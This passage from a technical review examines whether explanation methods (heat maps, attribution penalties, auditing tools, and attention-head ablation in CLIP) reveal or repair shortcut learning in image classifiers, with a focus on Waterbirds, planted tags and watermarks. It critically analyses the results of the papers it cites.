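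More visible watermarks also got a larger share of SHAP's maps, although the networks relied on faint ones just as much. This makes the maps less useful for finding shortcuts, since people are likely to notice the more visible watermarks without help.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the birds carry some information too, and the right division of the map is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to find a lower limit. Let $a$ be the accuracy with only the altered area $M$, only the original image $O$, both or neither. The value of $M$ is

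$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M, O) - a(O)\right]$$

A perfect network has $a(M) = a(M, O) = 1$ and $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$, and $a(O)$ can't exceed $r$. Dividing $M$'s Shapley value by the sum of the values for $M$ and $O$ gives $M$ a share of at least $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.75$, at least three quarters of the map should lie on the alteration. SHAP's maps followed this pattern for watermarks, but the gradient's maps did so only for images that had the watermark. For the other alterations, even SHAP failed, although it is designed to approximate Shapley values.

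Together with those from the pasted dogs, these results favour SHAP for a watermark and Grad-CAM for a large object, and give little reason to trust any of the methods on a change of colour or brightness. No method leads in every test. Kernel SHAP had the lowest score on the relaxed reference for birds on sky, and Grad-CAM, the best of the heat maps for pasted objects, did not do well on the altered bird photographs. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before explaining the model they care about, developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method highlights it.

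### Similar accuracy, different maps

Yang and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps and accuracies for several versions of CLIP on Waterbirds. They froze the image and text networks and trained only the final layers that connect the two. Their adjusted IoU is the overlap between the bird's bounding box and the map for the correct class, divided by the sum of that overlap and the overlap for the strongest competing class. A value of 0.5 means both maps cover the bird equally well. The table gives the results for the group with the lowest accuracy, which was landbirds on water for the ResNet version and waterbirds on land for the transformer.

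| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: adjusted IoU | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: adjusted IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained CLIP) | 44.9% | 0.479 | 34.0% | 0.551 |
| Standard | 54.4% | 0.139 | 58.1% | 0.680 |
| CLIP's own loss | 77.1% | 0.128 | 89.7% | 0.697 |
| Group DRO | 73.7% | 0.274 | 90.8% | 0.644 |
| Loss that separates the groups | 77.5% | 0.587 | 90.5% | 0.709 |

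Among the ResNets, training with CLIP's own loss and with the loss that separates the groups led to almost the same worst-group accuracy, but the adjusted IoU was 0.128 with CLIP's loss and 0.587 with the other. Among the transformers, group DRO was nearly 33 points more accurate than standard training, but its heat maps fitted the birds slightly less well.

The paper attributes the low scores to group DRO still relying on the background despite its good accuracy. That could be true, since accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance, but Grad-CAM may instead be failing to track a change in reliance. Pretrained CLIP has the lowest accuracy in both columns but a better adjusted IoU than three of the four trained ResNets, which is hard to explain if the maps show how strongly a model relies on the background. Swapping the backgrounds behind the same birds would show whether group DRO still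 relies on them.

### Repairing a model through its heat map

If a heat map really shows what a model uses, forcing the map off the background should make the model stop using the background. Researchers have tried this by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong predictions, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$ penalises a map that highlights the wrong area, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. People have to mark the right area in at least some of the training images.

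Penalizing the gradient on the background may not work, because training may change the map without changing the model's reliance on the background. Suppose the background is a single number $b$, equal to 1 for water and −1 for land, and adds $\tanh(kb)$ to the score for "waterbird". The gradient with respect to $b$ is $k(1 - \tanh^2 k)$ on either background. Raising $k$ from 1 to 5 cuts the gradient from 0.42 to 0.0009, so the penalty nearly vanishes, but the effect of swapping land for water grows from 1.5 to 2.0. The map would then be nearly blank on the background, even though the model relies on the background more than before.

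Rao and colleagues tried such penalties on Waterbirds-100, where bird type and background always match in the training images. They used a B-cos network, whose output for each image is a weighted sum of the pixels. The terms of that sum form the heat map. They drew boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images, about 50 in total. Their energy loss is the negative of the EPG share, so it rewards any map that stays inside the box. The older $L_1$ loss also pushes the map to fill the whole box, including corners that contain no bird.

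They repeated the experiment with the task reversed, so that the network had to classify the background and the heat map had to highlight only the area outside the box. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over four runs.

| Training | Birds: worst group | Birds: overall | Backgrounds: worst group | Backgrounds: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
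| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| $L_1$ loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

The energy loss raised worst-group accuracy by 12.7 points when the task was to classify birds and by 6.2 points when it was to classify backgrounds. A penalty that only made the network simpler might have helped with one task, but it's less likely to have helped with both, because they depend on opposite features. So this network's heat maps seem to track something that affects its behaviour.

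Even after the repair, the network misclassified almost 44% of waterbirds on land. AutoBackSwap, which uses no heat map, reached 92.2% accuracy on the worst group, though with a different network and more annotated images. Heat maps are also easier to change than accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Rao and colleagues raised the EPG share by up to 23 points with boxes on only 25 images, while the classification score fell by 0.3 points.

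A penalty on areas of the image works only if the shortcut and the core feature are in different places. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) tests this on two versions of MNIST. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch in a corner indicates the class. In its version of ColorMNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in training, and the test set inverts the colours. With standard training, test accuracy was 60.1% on DecoyMNIST and 0.2% on ColorMNIST, so colour misled the network almost every time. Three explanation penalties raised accuracy on DecoyMNIST to between 97% and 99%. On ColorMNIST, the same three scored 31.0%, 10.0% and 0.2%, while guessing would give 10%.

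The penalties worked poorly on ColorMNIST because colour and shape share the same pixels. The 31.0% came from the method CDEP, which *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes in more detail. CDEP can penalise the importance of combinations of features as well as single features. This helps somewhat with coloured digits because one pixel shows the colour, but only a group of pixels shows the shape. Penalising the importance of single pixels therefore discourages the use of colour without discouraging the use of shape, though the network still got more than two thirds of the test images wrong.

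Attribution can also guide a repair without a penalty. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) start with a trained network and a pair of images, one with the shortcut and one without. They apply Integrated Gradients to every layer, using the image with the shortcut as the baseline. The scores in each layer add up to the change in output between the two images, so the layers are comparable. They then weight the scores by the direction in which an edit would change the layer, choose the layer with the largest result, and adjust its weights so that the image with the shortcut produces the same activity there as the clean image. They repeat these steps until the two outputs are close enough.

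They tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with a planted pattern, and on photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches as the shortcut. The edits used one clean image for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ten for the skin lesions. The table gives the gap between accuracy with and without the shortcut, in percentage points.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 5.6 | 10.4 | 26.0 |
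| Edit to the last feature layer | 2.2 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Edit to the layer chosen by attribution | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Overall accuracy changed by at most about 1.5 points. Most of the improvement comes from the edit itself, since editing a fixed layer already closes much of the gap. Attribution might explain the rest, which is the difference between the last two rows and is small on CIFAR-10. Some of that difference may instead come from the number of layers edited, because the guided version can edit several in turn and the fixed version only one. The method also needs a clean copy of an image that contains the shortcut, so someone must already know what the shortcut is.

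### When the map changes more than the model

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured separately how much such training changes a model's maps and how much it changes its behaviour. They placed clothing items from Fashion-MNIST on photographs from CIFAR-10. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image, and it matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test set the shortcut was random, so with ten classes it matched in 10% of the images.

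They compared four additions to the training loss, first on a ResNet-18 without pretraining and then on a pretrained vision transformer. Two of them act on the heat map. *Invariance* penalises heat map scores outside the clothing item, and *alignment* pushes the map to match its outline. The other two change the training images and use no heat map. *Sufficiency* adds images that show only the item, and *uncertainty* discourages confident predictions when the item is missing.

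The two additions that act on the map raised the share of the map on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and changed the maps less. All these gains are somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each addition by the accuracy it gave on the same test set.

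To see what the networks relied on, they also tested them on images with only the item and images with only the shortcut, and took the difference:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{item}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Without any addition, networks trained with the corner square did better on the square than on the item at every strength of the correlation. Sufficiency shifted $\Phi$ towards the item most reliably, and the changes from invariance and alignment were smaller and less regular. Tests of single features can mislead, but here the result agrees with the accuracies on complete images.

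The effect on behaviour depended on the kind of shortcut. Sufficiency worked best for the corner square and for backgrounds with a strong correlation, because cutting the item out of the image leaves both behind. It did much less for the colour cast, which also covers the item, because a mask can't separate a colour from the object that has it, as with the coloured digits. Invariance and alignment came closer to sufficiency on the colour cast, but their gains were still small and inconsistent.

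How much the maps improved also depended on the method used to make them. Training used the plain gradient, and the maps improved most for that gradient and two related methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Maps from LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image improved less, and less consistently. If the network had simply stopped using the shortcut, all these methods should have shown it. The uneven result suggests that training partly changed the gradients without changing what the network uses, as in the example with $\tanh$.

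Dembinsky and colleagues also checked the maps against the networks by altering the highest-scoring pixels first and recording how early and how strongly the output changed. For the ResNet, the original maps often did well on this test. With the corner square, they could do well because they highlighted the square, which the network was using. After training with all four additions together on the 95% version, accuracy with random shortcuts rose, the network relied more on the item, and the maps shifted to the item. But the maps did worse on the pixel test. The training had apparently changed the maps more than the network, which still responded to the square in places where its map no longer showed it.

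## Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody has named?

In most of the heat map tests so far, the tester knew the shortcut, chose images that contained it and checked one area of the map. An auditor who examines someone else's model doesn't know what the shortcut is. The available images may not contain it, and if they do, the auditor has to notice it among everything else in the picture.

The auditor must also avoid flagging sound models. Suppose 10 out of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and a method flags 8 of them but also 30% of the 90 sound ones. Then 27 of the 35 flagged models are sound. A test that includes only models with a shortcut can't measure how often a method flags sound ones.

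Shortcuts are easier to find in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST than they often are in practice, because every photograph shows land or water and every digit is red or green. A shortcut such as a hospital's mark may appear on only some X-rays. The main studies of unnamed shortcuts therefore use other datasets.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and tell ten dog breeds apart. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those of children before puberty had the tag.

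They first checked what each network relied on, without using an explanation. If $j$ is the class that had the shortcut in training, $f(x)$ the predicted class and $x + c$ the image with the shortcut added, their score is

$$S = P\left[f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\right]$$

They treated a network as relying on the shortcut if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. Like a background swap, this test changes one feature and observes the output. But it counts only changed predictions, so a "clean" network may still respond slightly to the tag.

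They then compared heat maps by structural similarity (SSIM) in four ways.

| Measure | Map | Compared with | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Shortcut network, image with the shortcut | Reference that highlights only the shortcut | The map shows the shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut network, image without the shortcut | Clean network, same image | An auditor with only such images sees nothing unusual |
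| False alarm | Clean network, image with the shortcut | Shortcut network, same image | The maps don't separate the two networks |
| False alarm against reference | Clean network, image with the shortcut | Reference that highlights only the shortcut | The map highlights a feature that the network doesn't use |

The next table gives the similarity to the reference for images with the tag. An auditor needs this similarity to be clearly higher for the network that relies on the tag than for the clean network.

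| Method | Bone age: shortcut | Bone age: clean | Knee: shortcut | Knee: clean | Dogs: shortcut | Dogs: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the clean network than for the one that relied on the tag. The largest difference in the expected direction was 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on bone age. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores for shortcut networks in all three tasks, but also for clean ones. Yang and Kim found the same weakness with their pasted dogs.

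The known-shortcut scores were 0.47 to 0.88 with the tag and 0.13 to 0.35 with the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps don't reliably show reliance on blur. But another table in their appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on bone age, and they don't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues also found heat maps unreliable for alterations other than watermarks, so the conclusion may well hold even though the numbers are uncertain.

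When the image contained no tag, the two bone-age networks' maps had a similarity of 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps don't alert an auditor to an unknown shortcut. But their own rule of thumb counts values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. Maps from two clean networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, and without that comparison it's hard to say whether the tag caused the difference. Even if it did, the maps couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the image.

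### Concepts, training images and people

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, using as concepts the regions of the hand that a radiologist would inspect. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV distinguished the shortcut networks from the clean ones, but it failed for blur. With only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test showed no difference between the two kinds of network. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

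A variant called ACE cuts images into segments and uses those as the concepts, so a person doesn't need to name them. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ had more weight:

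$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Adebayo and colleagues calculated this for a simpler model trained to imitate the network. For a test image with a planted shortcut, the shortcut network's most influential training images included more images with the same shortcut. An auditor could notice this, but only after choosing such a test image.

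A common quality measure for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share rose for networks with a shortcut, presumably because all the training images with the shortcut came from one class. An auditor who relied on this measure would trust the faulty network more.

Finally, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, using the same five-point scale as in the 2020 user study. Adebayo and colleagues told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives median ratings.

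| Explanation | Uninformed: clean | Uninformed: shortcut | Informed: clean | Informed: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the informed participants who saw TCAV explanations gave the shortcut model a median rating below the midpoint of 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for uninformed participants. That conclusion is strict, because uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the shortcut model one point below the clean one, the same difference as for informed participants with TCAV. The explanations may have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the model. A lower rating doesn't mean that a participant had identified the shortcut.

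### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reach a more favourable result and criticise the SSIM measures. Their artificial "ideal" heat map, which always highlights the feature a model uses, scored 1.000 on the known-shortcut measure, while a map of random noise scored 0.965.

This is surprising, because Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.00023 between two random images. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the SSIM formula might explain the difference, since SSIM is close to 1 for any two maps whose values are tiny compared with these constants. In any case, the same score can mean different things in different set-ups.

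Cardozo and colleagues replace SSIM with a classifier that looks at one explanation and predicts whether it came from a network with a shortcut:

1. Train 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 clean ones.
2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train the classifier on them.
3. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

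The EDS is the classifier's accuracy in the last step, and guessing would give 0.5. The original plan was to use the classifier's loss, but the classifiers were often not accurate enough for this to work. For the best possible classifier, the loss in bits equals $1 - D_{\text{JS}}$, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are.

The images showed computer-generated shapes, flat in dSprites and three-dimensional in 3dshapes. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. The explanations were Integrated Gradients maps, influential training images, and concepts extracted from the network's activity. The table gives the EDS for the hardest images, which contained no shortcut and belonged to classes that never had it in training.

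| Shortcut | dSprites: heat maps | dSprites: training images | dSprites: concepts | 3dshapes: heat maps | 3dshapes: training images | 3dshapes: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Stripe | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Noise | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Such images contain no shortcut to highlight, and the artificial ideal heat map scored 0.49 on them. Real heat maps on 3dshapes scored at least 0.98, so the classifier must have used something other than a highlighted shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of it in the maps. It might be an effect of the shortcut on how the network processes every image, or a by-product of training on different data, such as a change in the overall strength of the gradients. One could test this by running the classifier on networks whose training data had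 been changed in some other way that created no shortcut.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "unknown" differently when describing shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person could find a shortcut without being told about it. The classifier in the EDS study was trained on 140 networks labelled as clean or not, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect. Someone must already have named the shortcut to prepare such a training set. It's quite possible that explanations contain traces of a shortcut but people still can't use them to find it. To work as an audit tool, the classifier would have to recognise kinds of shortcut that were missing from its training data.

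The EDS also combines missed shortcuts and false alarms in one number. Over all dSprites images, heat maps scored 0.80 for the square. If the errors were evenly split between the two types, one in five explanations from a clean network would lead to a report of a shortcut that isn't there.

### Comparing a model with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, take into account how much normal networks differ from one another. Let $z$ be the suspect network's explanation of an image, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the explanations from $n$ normal networks, and $d$ a measure of how different two pictures look to people. Their anomaly score is

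$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

A score of 1 means the suspect network differs from the normal networks as much as they differ from each other. Denain and Steinhardt used 12 normal ResNet-50s, averaged the score over 50 images, and counted a network as detected if it scored higher than all 12 normal ones.

Five explanation methods were tested on 24 abnormal networks. Four of the networks had a shortcut because the number of the correct class was printed in a corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of their training images. Integrated Gradients detected all four and Guided Backpropagation detected two. Grad-CAM, a combination of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, and synthetic images that exaggerate what a layer responds to each detected one. None of the five methods detected a network trained on photographs with blurred faces, or any of three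 networks trained without one of the classes. The methods did much better on networks with clearly lower accuracy on ordinary images, but an auditor could have spotted those networks without an explanation.

An auditor who finds a high anomaly score must still work out what is wrong. Denain and Steinhardt therefore checked whether the score was higher for images with the printed number than for images without it. With Integrated Gradients, the AUC for this comparison was between 77% and 85% for three of the networks, but only 42%, below chance, for the network trained with a number on every image.

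The detection rule can also raise false alarms. If a thirteenth normal network is no different from the other 12, it has about a 1 in 13 chance of scoring highest. The formula as written increases this chance, because each of the 12 scores includes the network's zero distance from itself, which lowers their average to 11/12, compared with 1 for a new normal network.

For Waterbirds, an auditor would have trouble finding normal networks to compare with a suspect one. Networks trained on the usual 95/5 data would all tend to use the background, so a suspect network that did the same would look normal. To train networks that don't use the background, the auditor would already have to know that it is a shortcut.

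### Auditing tools tried on Waterbirds

AttributionScanner is a visual tool that groups images so that a person can look for patterns. Xuan, Piazentin Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, designed it to work without background labels. For each image, it takes the network's late-layer activity $F_{ij}$ at every grid position and averages it with the Grad-CAM weights $W_{ij}$:

$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} F_{ij} W_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} = 1$$

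The tool groups images with similar $F_W$ and shows a synthetic picture of what each group has in common. The user can sort the groups by accuracy, inspect their heat maps and mark whether the model uses the core feature or a shortcut for a group. The tool then estimates which other groups are likely to have the same problem.

On Waterbirds, the tool produced 46 groups. Machine-learning experts who used it started with the least accurate group, whose maps highlighted water. In another inaccurate group, the maps highlighted land, and the network had mistaken many waterbirds for landbirds. The experts marked six groups as cases of the network relying on a shortcut. Xuan and colleagues then added noise to the highlighted regions of images in those groups and retrained the network, which raised accuracy from 85.7% to 89.6%. When they also used the tool's own estimates, accuracy reached 90.4%.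 These percentages match whole numbers of images out of the 1,199 in the validation set, so the last gain corresponds to ten more correct images. Xuan and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy.

The experts already knew that the background was probably the shortcut, but worked as if they didn't. People who expect water and land will recognise them in a heat map more easily than people who don't. Sorting by accuracy also helps most when the data contain many birds on unusual backgrounds, as the validation set does. With the 95/5 split, far fewer errors would point to the background.

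Xuan and colleagues didn't audit a clean model, so we don't know how often the ten experts who praised the tool would have marked groups in one. Grad-CAM maps of a clean model may also cover some background, especially around small birds. A fairer test would give auditors a mixture of clean and shortcut models without saying which was which or what to look for.

Counterfactual alignment, from Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, needs a candidate shortcut before it starts. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it, first encodes the photograph. The method then changes the code so that the "waterbird" classifier becomes less confident, and rebuilds the image from the new code. A second classifier, trained to recognise water, looks at the rebuilt image before and after the change.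 The relative change is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{water}}}{\Delta_{\text{waterbird}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference that the change makes to that classifier's output. A value near 1 means that removing the evidence for "waterbird" also removed the evidence for water. Cohen and colleagues compared standard training with group DRO and Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to images that a first network got wrong.

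| Training | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The relative change ranks the three models in the same order as the AUC, which is encouraging, though three models are few. None of them is clean, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 0.25 comes from reliance on the background. The water classifier also learned from Waterbirds images and may partly recognise water by the birds. Making the bird look less like a waterbird would then lower the water classifier's output even if the "waterbird" classifier ignored the background. Cohen and colleagues describe this problem in general terms and suggest using several classifiers trained on different datasets.

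They did include an unbiased comparison in a test on faces. For one photograph, the relative change between a "smiling" classifier and an "arched eyebrows" classifier was 0.01. It rose to 0.97 when they added part of the eyebrow classifier's output to the smiling score.

The method also suggested a feature that nobody had named. When Cohen and colleagues altered a photograph of a mallard to make the group DRO model less confident, the nostrils shrank. They point out that some seabirds have an enlarged nasal gland at the base of the bill, so the model may associate large nostrils with waterbirds. This is a hypothesis, because the evidence is a single image and their autoencoder had difficulty changing bird features.

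Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, also start from a named shortcut. They compare heat maps from three models: the audited model, a model trained to recognise the background, and a bird classifier trained on balanced data. For each image, they rank grid cells by each model's heat map scores. They then remove from the first two rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking predicts. The cells where the remainders agree form a shortcut map. A similar comparison with the balanced model gives a task map, and the method groups images with similar pairs of maps.

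They built their own version of Waterbirds with 10,000 training images, 98% of which show a bird on its usual background. The task maps mostly covered the centre of the image, where the birds usually are, and the shortcut maps were more diffuse. To test the maps, they masked an eighth of the grid cells and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. They also used the maps to weaken the network's activity in shortcut regions and strengthen it in task regions. The table gives results in percentages and percentage points, using maps averaged over groups of similar images.

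| Change | ResNet-50: gap | ResNet-50: accuracy | Transformer: gap | Transformer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 89.1 | 41.6 | 81.4 |
| Mask shortcut cells | 25.9 | 90.4 | 42.5 | 82.5 |
| Mask task cells | 83.0 | 62.6 | 81.9 | 62.9 |
| Mask random cells | 59.3 | 80.4 | 53.9 | 78.8 |
| Change activity inside the network | 18.8 | 92.8 | 31.9 | 85.1 |

Masking the task cells hurt performance the most, which suggests that they contain much of the bird. Masking the shortcut cells didn't narrow the gap, perhaps because the rest of the background was still visible. Changing the network's internal activity did narrow it, and after five rounds the transformer's gap was down to 23.9 points. Part of this improvement may come from strengthening the centre of the image, which would help the network classify birds even if the shortcut map was wrong.

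A cell can also enter the shortcut map because both models give it less weight than expected. Achara and colleagues therefore warn against treating the maps as ground truth for what causes a prediction. They used the balanced model only as a reference and didn't audit it or another clean model. Running the same procedure on a second balanced model would show how much apparent agreement with the background model occurs even when no shortcut has been planted.

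## Do component and circuit methods find the parts that carry the shortcut?

Component and circuit methods are meant to find the neurons, attention heads or learned features through which an image's background affects a network's output. A heat map can at best show that the network responds to the background, such as the water around a bird. Researchers know which background they planted in each image but not which components respond to it, so they test the methods indirectly. They ablate the components that a method links to the background, then check whether worst-group accuracy rises while average accuracy holds steady.

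### Attention heads labelled with text

Most of these tests use CLIP without training it on Waterbirds. CLIP classifies a bird by comparing the image with two captions, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and choosing the closer one. Any reliance on the background therefore comes from CLIP's training data, not from the 95/5 pairing.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. The final representation $M(x)$ of an image $x$ is therefore a sum. If $c_h(x)$ is what attention head $h$ adds directly and $r(x)$ is everything else, then

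$$M(x) = \sum_h c_h(x) + r(x), \qquad f(x) = w \cdot M(x) = \sum_h w \cdot c_h(x) + w \cdot r(x)$$

Here $w$ is the "waterbird" caption's representation minus the "landbird" caption's, so a positive $f$ means "waterbird". (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which the paper treats separately.)

On ImageNet, replacing the direct contributions of all layers other than attention layers with their averages cost only one to three points of accuracy. Nearly all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in the CLIP model called ViT-L. To find out what each of these heads responds to, Gandelsman and colleagues use an algorithm called TextSpan:

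1. Collect the head's contributions for many images.
2. From a pool of 3,498 short descriptions, pick the one along whose direction the contributions vary most.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then repeat.

A person labels the heads by reading their lists of phrases. One head's list starts with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", which suggests that the head responds to shape. Another head's list includes "Urban park greenery" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", which suggests that it responds to location.

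The descriptions capture most of what the heads do. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 descriptions could express, and averaged out everything else, ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, against 75.3% for the full model. But a label such as "location" summarises only the top descriptions on a head's list, and some lists are mixed. One head's top five include dogs, toddlers, a baby, sports and a "Serene waterfront scene". Few people would call this a location head, but it may well respond to the water behind a bird.

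For the Waterbirds test, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated every head they had labelled as responding to location. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. Yeo, Mao and colleagues later reran the method on models of the same three sizes in *Debiasing CLIP* (2025). The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| CLIP model | Original: before | Original: location heads ablated | Original: best random draw | Rerun: before | Rerun: location heads ablated |
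|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 49.7 | 62.3 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 44.5 | 61.8 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 50.3 | 58.7 |

Ablating the location heads beat the best random draw in all three models, which is good evidence that the labels carry some information about the heads. But the labels may explain only part of the gain, since the best random draw produced 10 of the 25 points in ViT-L and more than half of the gain in ViT-B. The best of five draws overstates the effect of a typical one, so the average and spread would have been more useful. Random heads may help because so many late heads respond to places. Several ViT-L lists contain countries or landscapes, and ten random late heads would probably include some of these.

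In the reruns, the gain for ViT-L fell from 25 to 17 points, and the starting accuracy of ViT-H differed from the original by 13 points. Different captions or a different person's reading of the lists could explain these changes. Average accuracy rose in all three reruns, by 2 to 6 points.

### Accuracy in all four groups

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to transformers that have no text network. The method splits each model's representation into contributions from its components, then trains a linear map for each component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's representation of the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, so that the map doesn't change which features dominate a component.

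They also replaced the hand-written labels with a score for how strongly a component responds to location. The score measures how closely the component's contribution follows the whole representation along the directions of seven phrases (sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh). In each model, they ablated the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds, replacing their contributions with averages over Waterbirds. They had also rebuilt the dataset without scenery photographs that already contained birds, which removed one of its known errors.

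The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The gaps show how many percentage points less accurate a model is on birds against the other class's usual background. They are calculated from the accuracies that Balasubramanian and colleagues report for all four groups.

| Model | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Waterbird gap: before | Waterbird gap: after | Landbird gap: before | Landbird gap: after |
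|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 6.8 | 41.4 | 11.3 |
| DeiT | 73.3 | 81.5 | 25.2 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 9.4 |
| DINO | 80.0 | 91.1 | 18.5 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Swin | 83.4 | 87.1 | 15.5 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 | 81.4 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 12.9 |

The gaps are better evidence than worst-group accuracy alone. In every model, ablation raised accuracy for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the gap narrowed for both classes. If ablation had only made the models more likely to answer "waterbird", accuracy would have risen for waterbirds on land but fallen for landbirds on water. The ablated components must therefore have carried information about the background that affected the answers.

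Average accuracy rises or falls depending on how the groups are weighted. The unweighted mean of CLIP's four group accuracies rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. With the weights that Sagawa and colleagues use, which reflect the sizes of the training groups, the average would have fallen from 92.1% to 84.2%. This is because CLIP lost about 10 points on each of the two groups with the usual background, which make up 95% of the weight. Some loss is expected when a model stops using a feature that usually helps it. But losing information about the birds would also lower accuracy in these groups, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these two causes.

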